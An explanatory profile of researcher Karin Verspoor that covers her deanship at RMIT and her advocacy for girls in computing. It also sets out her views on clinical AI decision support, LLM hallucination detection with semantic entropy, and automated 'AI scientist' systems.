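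Where the data were complete, 73% of doses agreed with the guidelines, with a 10% tolerance. Agreement varied greatly by drug. For dogs, 95% of cefovecin doses were within the recommended range, compared with 35% of doxycycline doses. For cats, 63% of enrofloxacin doses were too high.

Some of these apparent errors may come from product labels. At least one doxycycline label recommended 2.5 mg per kilogram a day, while the guideline dose was 10 mg, so a vet who followed that label would count as underdosing. The 73% also covers only the more complete records, and the study doesn't show whether vets who left out a weight or a reason chose their doses equally well.

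### Dean at RMIT

Verspoor became dean of RMIT's School of Computing Technologies in February 2021. The school was probably new, because a deputy dean's biography on RMIT University's *People* page places computer science in the School of Science as late as 2020.

The school teaches computer science, software engineering, data science, AI, cyber security and information technology. Its research also covers search engines, the design of technology for its users, digital health and computer science education. RMIT University's *Position Description* for an associate professor, a job advertisement from 2026, lists three disciplines under the dean:

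- Cyber Security and Software Systems
- Data Science and Artificial Intelligence
- Interaction, Technology and Information

According to the staff page, the dean heads an executive team with three deputy deans, who are responsible for learning and teaching, research, and engagement, which includes industry partnerships. Associate deans lead the disciplines. Verspoor therefore has overall charge of the school's courses, research and staff.

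The clearest change during her time is to the undergraduate degrees. According to RMIT's advertisement, a recent redesign gives all the school's undergraduates a common foundation in programming. The new model, "Bootcamp2Studio", uses immersive teaching and practical challenges. The advertisement also lists RMIT as 117th in the world for computer science and information systems in the 2026 QS rankings, but one year's ranking does not show whether the school improved under her.

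The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) elected her a fellow in 2024. ATSE's *Professor Karin Verspoor* credits her with "significant educational impact through curriculum and diversity initiatives", but names no programme and gives no numbers. The academy may have been referring partly to the redesign. There appear to be no public figures on how the redesign affected students' results or whether the share of women in the school has changed since 2021.

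She is also a fellow of the Australasian Institute of Digital Health, and a conference speaker profile lists her as a finalist in the 2022 Women in AI Awards for Australia and New Zealand. RMIT was a lead partner of the awards the following year, according to Digital Nation's *Minicast* (2023).

Digital Nation, ATSE and the conference profile call her "executive dean". RMIT's pages use "dean", and its staff page still listed her as dean in late November 2026. The titles appear to refer to the same job.

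### Girls and women in computing

Verspoor was writing publicly about diversity well before she became dean. *C'mon girls, let's program a better tech industry* (Verspoor, 2014) discussed Twitter's newly released figures, in which women made up 30% of staff but held only 10% of technical jobs.

Two years later, in *How to keep more girls in IT at schools*, Verspoor (2016) looked for causes at school. She observed that ordinary IT classes mostly taught skills such as email and spreadsheets. Programming was usually left to coding clubs, which attracted children who already liked technology. A girl who thought of computing as a hobby for boys might never try programming.

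She offered several possible reasons why girls stayed away: parents buy more gadgets for boys, computer games have few female heroes, and girls may not feel welcome in the clubs. She proposed making computing as normal a part of school as reading and arithmetic. A report by Australia's Digital Careers group had also recommended compulsory, sustained teaching. Victoria's new digital technologies curriculum had taken effect in late 2015, and students were to learn computational thinking from 2017.

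That June she had chaired a panel of women with careers in IT. One panellist said being told she couldn't do something only made her more determined, and an informal poll suggested many in the audience felt the same. Verspoor thought a career in computing shouldn't require such determination. The poll fits her argument, but the audience were mostly women who had succeeded in IT, so it is little evidence of why others left or never started.

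Compulsory classes would certainly introduce more girls to programming, but they might not lead more of them to choose it as a career. Verspoor was optimistic in expecting stereotypes to fade once girls and boys learned together. RMIT's common programming course similarly gives every student the same start, but it reaches only people who have already enrolled in a computing degree, and her 2016 article was mainly about girls who never enrol in one.

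### A prize-winning tool for aged care

In 2024 a tool that RMIT helped to develop won two national prizes. It looks for signs that aged-care residents' health is getting worse. These signs are easy to miss because they can be physical, mental or related to everyday abilities, and busy staff may record them in different places.

The software monitors the forms and free-text notes in a resident's electronic record for 36 indicators of decline. It calculates a frailty index and warns of the risk of falls, depression and death. Staff see the results for each resident on a dashboard. RMIT developed it with Telstra Health, which supplies software to aged-care homes, and the Digital Health Cooperative Research Centre, which brings together universities and companies.

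The first prize was Cooperative Research Australia's Award for Impact, which RMIT University announced in July in *Trailblazing digital health collaboration to improve aged care wins national prize*. The second was Research Australia's Digital and Data Health Innovation Award in November. RMIT's *Aged care digital health tool recognised again on national stage* includes a photograph of Verspoor among those receiving it and quotes her as dean.

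Tabinda Sarwar, a data scientist, led the project at RMIT. The July announcement does not mention Verspoor, and neither article describes any technical contribution by her. Her only documented role was leading the school and representing it at the second award.

RMIT reports that homes send nearly 40% of residents to hospital each year, and that earlier action could prevent up to 40% of these transfers. The tool could "benefit over 60,000 elderly residents", but in July 2024 Telstra Health was still planning how to add it to its software. Nursing staff had taken part in usability studies and the tool had gone through clinical validation, but RMIT's announcements contain no accuracy figures or evidence that it had reduced hospital visits.

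## What does she say about relying on AI in medicine and science?

Verspoor has argued since at least 2022 that software should help clinicians decide instead of deciding for them. In *Tasks as needs*, Lederman, Lederman and Verspoor (2022) ask why hospitals use so few of the programs that researchers have written to read medical notes, even though work on them began in the 1960s. Other researchers had blamed poor data, biased models, unrealistic tests and awkward software. The three accept those explanations but think the main problem is that researchers design the programs to make clinicians' decisions for them.

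In their terms, most researchers treat "tasks as decisions", writing programs that either solve a language problem that has little to do with a clinician's work or go straight from the notes to a conclusion about the patient. Under "tasks as needs", researchers would first ask what a clinician has to know to make a particular decision, then write software to find it. Either kind of program can be part of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or advice for decisions about patients.

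Verspoor included her own work in the criticism. She had helped build a system that predicted, early in a hospital stay, which cost category a patient would fall into, but nobody had found a practical use for it.

The article's biggest example of failure is IBM's Watson Health. IBM invested at least $5 billion in AI for health care and announced more than 50 partnerships, but almost none of the projects produced anything clinically useful. This example only partly supports the argument. Watson failed to meet a need, because it gave clinicians little information they couldn't easily find already. But it also worked badly with hospitals' record systems, a problem that a tool designed around clinicians' needs could have too.

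### Deciding when a patient can go home

The article's main example is the decision to discharge a patient with heart failure. Two earlier teams had written programs that searched the notes of patients with heart disease for warning signs. One looked for signs such as "skips medicines" and "excessive fluid intake", and the other for drug abuse, unstable housing and poor social support. Both teams then used statistics to relate these signs to whether patients came back to hospital.

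Lederman and colleagues think it is useful to find such facts, but object to reducing them to one number, such as the probability of readmission, or to a recommendation that discharge is safe. The number leaves out causes that may not appear in a patient's record, such as nurse staffing or the coordination of care after discharge. It also doesn't help much with questions clinicians face on a ward, such as why this patient should keep a bed when four people are waiting in the emergency department.

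Verspoor (2023), in *AI for healthcare*, a talk at the MEDINFO health computing conference in Sydney that July, drew the contrast as a diagram. In one half, a single tool takes in the clinical data and produces a yes or a no. In the other half, the clinician decides, using five tools that each look for one kind of evidence:

- how the patient's signs and symptoms are changing
- social support at home
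- nutrition and eating behaviour
- adverse drug reactions
- evidence of infection

The 2022 article suggests combining evidence of this kind in a tally. The clinician chooses the factors and a comparison group, the software searches the notes for each factor, and the screen shows how many count for and against discharge. If a patient's symptoms are improving, she is eating well and she has no infection, but she has reacted badly to a drug and lives alone, the tally is three to two in favour of discharge. A clinician who knows that the patient's sister is about to move in can discount the fact that she lives alone, which a yes-or-no tool working only from the notes could not do.

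A plain tally gives every factor the same weight, although a dangerous drug reaction should outweigh a good appetite. Lederman and colleagues admit that the method is very simple, and they would allow statistical weights. But weighted factors add up to a score, and a busy clinician may treat it much like the single number Lederman and colleagues wanted to avoid. The five tools can also make mistakes, and a clinician who reads "no evidence of infection" may not check the notes. The article only sketches the tool and does not test whether clinicians make better decisions with it.

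### "Not yet medical grade"

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made large language models (LLMs) the main subject of this debate. An LLM learns from examples, as Verspoor had wanted Webmind to do in 2000, and it writes an answer by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. This process doesn't guarantee that the answer is true, and a fluent statement that is false or has no basis is called a hallucination.

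Coiera, Verspoor and Hansen (2023), in *We need to chat about artificial intelligence*, described the LLMs of June 2023 as "story tellers, not truth tellers", because these systems modelled how people talk about the world but had no model of the world itself. But they also called such concerns "hostage to progress" and wrote that it would be foolish to see the AI of that time as anything other than a step towards more powerful systems.

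Eight days later, in *AI is already being used in health care*, written for The Conversation, Verspoor, Hansen and Coiera (2023) called for evidence that AI tools were "medical grade" before clinicians used them on patients. For example, a tool developed on old data from a New York hospital should go through a careful trial with current patients in Broome, a remote town in Western Australia, before anyone there trusts it. Randomised controlled trials would provide the best evidence.

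The article's full title says only that "not all of it" is medical grade. Verspoor's MEDINFO slides, a few weeks later, were blunter: "AI is not yet medical grade". She listed several reasons:

- Generative models hallucinate.
- A model that learns from biased data gives biased results.
- Data can drift. Patients, treatments and record-keeping change, so a tool may get worse with age.
- A tool may not generalise to new patients or work in a different hospital.
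- Developers often report average performance, which can hide poor results for some groups.

An average can hide a tool's poor accuracy in a smaller group. Suppose a tool is right for 95% of 900 patients in one group and 60% of 100 patients in another. It is right for 855 + 60 = 915 of the 1,000, an overall accuracy of 91.5%, even though it is wrong for two in five patients in the smaller group.

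These are good reasons to test a tool, but they don't show that every tool would fail. Neither the article nor the slides set a threshold for "medical grade". A program that measures tumours also needs different evidence from a general chatbot. Verspoor and colleagues reported that some tools could detect suspicious skin lesions as well as a dermatologist.

She took the same position in September 2024, after a British study suggested that 20% of general practitioners were using AI. In RMIT University's *Are we ready for Dr ChatGPT?*, she called it "dangerous" to use generative AI as a doctor, particularly commercial systems with no specific clinical training. She said such models mixed anecdotes from the internet with medical literature and had no access to patients' records. She was also cautious about AI scribes, which write up consultations, because there was too little evidence of how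 well they worked in real clinics.

The objection about records was already weakening. Coiera and colleagues had noted in 2023 that the records company Epic had agreed with Microsoft to build GPT-4 into its software. But The Medical Republic's *AI health tools are here to stay* reports that generative AI tools sometimes give unsafe health advice even when they have access to a medical record.

### Is a clinician with AI better than either alone?

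The MEDINFO slides also show the ranking "Human + AI > Human > AI" beside Charles Friedman's "fundamental theorem" of biomedical informatics. Friedman proposed in 2009 that a person working with an information resource does better than the same person without it. Nobody has proved this mathematically, and it doesn't cover how well the resource would do on its own. Lederman and colleagues infer that a tool designed to outperform unaided people violates a core principle of the field, but this doesn't follow, because software could help a clinician and still do better without one.

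*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) allows a comparison of all three. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. They then saw an answer from a system called CORA and the passages it cited. CORA searches guidelines and a textbook before an LLM answers. The physicians rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

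| Who answered | Correct out of 736 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physicians with CORA | 608 | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 644 | 87.5% |

The last row comes from adding up the study's counts. CORA was right in 171 of the 215 cases that physicians initially got wrong, and 473 of the 521 they initially got right.

Physicians did better with CORA than without it, which fits Verspoor's ranking. The rest of the ranking fails on these questions, because CORA alone did better than physicians with or without its help. Chanda and colleagues say that earlier studies of LLMs without citations also found that assisted physicians did not exceed the AI's own accuracy. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, which a clinic could install on its own computers but which was not the strongest model available. GPT-5 scored 92.7% without any searching on the larger set from which the researchers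 drew their questions.

Either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right in 692 of the 736 cases (94%), so a physician who always knew when to defer would have beaten CORA. In practice, physicians kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases where CORA could have corrected them. They also gave up their answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong.

Citations had a lot to do with this. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who saw no support in the citations kept their answer 23 times out of 25, compared with 8 times out of 23 for those who thought a citation supported CORA. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, but the result still gives reason to doubt that citing sources makes clinicians check an answer more carefully.

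The study also had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so part of the improvement may have come from a second look. Its exam-style questions left out most of what a clinician learns from meeting a patient, and Verspoor's argument relies on that context. CORA supplies a finished answer, whereas her discharge tools would supply only evidence, and another trial would have to test whether clinicians are less easily misled by those tools. Her case for the tools would be stronger without the claim that people outperform AI, which is already false for some medical tasks.

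### Using one LLM to check another

In June 2024, Verspoor wrote a commentary in *Nature* on a new method for detecting hallucinations. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers that may change when someone repeats the question. The method has three steps:

1. Ask an LLM the same question several times.
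2. Use a language model to group the answers by meaning, so that different wordings of the same claim go together.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread.

In the simplest version, *p* is the share of answers in a group, and the semantic entropy *H* is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, added up over all the groups. Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another’s Lies?* has a convenient example, with four answers to a question about where the Eiffel Tower is. Three say Paris in different words, and one says Rome. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so:

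*H* = −(0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25) = 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81 bits

The entropy would be 0 if all four answers said Paris and 2 bits if they named four different cities. Grouping the answers by meaning matters because a program that looked only at the wording would also calculate 2 bits for four differently phrased answers that all said Paris. High semantic entropy is a warning that the model may be making things up. According to Scientific American, the method was about 10% better at separating right answers from wrong ones than approaches such as asking a model to check its own work.

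Verspoor called the approach "fighting fire with fire", as quoted in Scimex's *Could AI help us detect when AI is lying?*. One LLM answered the questions, another grouped the answers, and a third evaluated the results. She wrote that using an LLM to evaluate a method that relies on LLMs "does seem circular, and might be biased".

The circularity matters more for some tasks than others. A model can distinguish Paris from Rome even if it can't locate the Eiffel Tower. Judging whether a long medical answer is correct is harder, and two LLMs trained on similar text may make the same mistake. The method also misses errors that a model repeats. If all four answers put the tower in Rome, the entropy is 0. Verspoor told Scientific American that the paper "only covers one little corner of this space", and that trust in LLMs needed a limit.

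A 2025 review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, still recommends semantic entropy as a safety check in clinical work because it needs no retraining and works with different models. The review treats it as one of several layers of protection, which fits Verspoor's reservation.

### The "AI scientist"

In August 2024, two months after the commentary, Verspoor wrote about an "AI scientist" from the Japanese company Sakana AI, in an article that ScienceAlert republished. The system used LLMs to propose machine learning ideas, write code for experiments, plot the results and write them up, for about $15 a paper.

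She wasn't surprised that an LLM could produce something that looked like a good paper, since it had learned from so many. She questioned whether the paper would be interesting. Sakana's system discarded ideas that were too similar to published work, then had another LLM review the finished paper. But that reviewer rated the papers weak at best, and Verspoor's own research had found that LLMs weren't very good at judging the risk of bias in medical studies. She expected both abilities to improve. She also pointed out that experiments in code are much easier to automate than physical ones.

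She was more concerned about the effect on science. "Paper mills" already sold fake research, and cheap AI-generated papers could overwhelm the people who check for errors. Future models trained on these papers might become worse at finding anything new. She preferred tools that help scientists find and compare existing work.

AI soon produced papers that human reviewers accepted. Undark (2026) reported in January on Carl, a system from the company Autoscience Institute. Conference reviewers accepted three of its four papers without knowing that an AI system was the author. The papers had involved varying amounts of human help. In March, *Nature* published a study of the AI Scientist by researchers from Sakana, the University of British Columbia and other institutions. The system can now take a project from first idea to finished paper without human help, according to UBC Science's *New AI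 scientist conducts its own research* (2026). One of the researchers, Jeff Clune, told Scientific American that "the AI gets to be the scientist", the role Verspoor wanted to keep for people.

Her doubts about using LLMs as judges have held up better. Sakana AI still uses an automated reviewer, which now combines five independent reviews. Averaging reviews reduces random mistakes, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share.

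Better papers also make her concern about volume more serious, because reviewers can't quickly reject papers that are good enough to publish. At $15 each, 1,000 papers cost $15,000, and they need 3,000 reviews if each paper has three human reviewers.

### Her advice to researchers

In January 2026, Verspoor discussed the benefits and risks of AI in research on an episode of Times Higher Education's podcast *Campus Talks* that had "Use your brain!" in its title. In *The Future Workforce*, a Public Sector Network interview before a 2026 event for public servants, she similarly said that people should understand enough about AI to know when to use it and when "to just rely on your brain".

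She thinks the choice of tool should start with the problem. For a decision that people make repeatedly, a tool built for that decision is often better, in her view. VetBERT, which sorted veterinary records by the reason for treatment, is one such tool. An LLM is more suitable for open-ended questions. She also wanted public servants to feel more confident about using AI.

Verspoor, in *Impacts of GenAI on Research*, a set of slides from 2024 or later, goes through a researcher's work task by task:

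| Task | What generative AI can help with | Her caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewing literature | Combining findings, with sources attached | A review needs critical reading and reasoning |
| Analysing data | Analysing and organising data on instruction | Hallucinations, and weak results in organising data |
| Peer review | Writing summaries and expanding short notes | Leaks of intellectual property, and generic reviews |
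| Funding proposals | Adapting an old proposal to a new scheme | Leaks of intellectual property, and doubtful novelty |

The cautions about what AI is able to do are likely to become outdated sooner than the others, since the AI Scientist already runs its own experiments. A better model does not solve the confidentiality problem, because a reviewer who uploads an unpublished paper to an outside service has still shared it.

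In the slides, Verspoor is more enthusiastic about using AI to suggest hypotheses, which builds on her work in text mining. Her example is fish oil and Raynaud's disease, a condition that restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. Some papers connect fish oil with thinner blood and less clumping of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. Others connect Raynaud's disease with thick blood and more clumping. Software that extracts both sets of facts can suggest fish oil as a treatment even if no single paper does, and researchers can then test it on patients.
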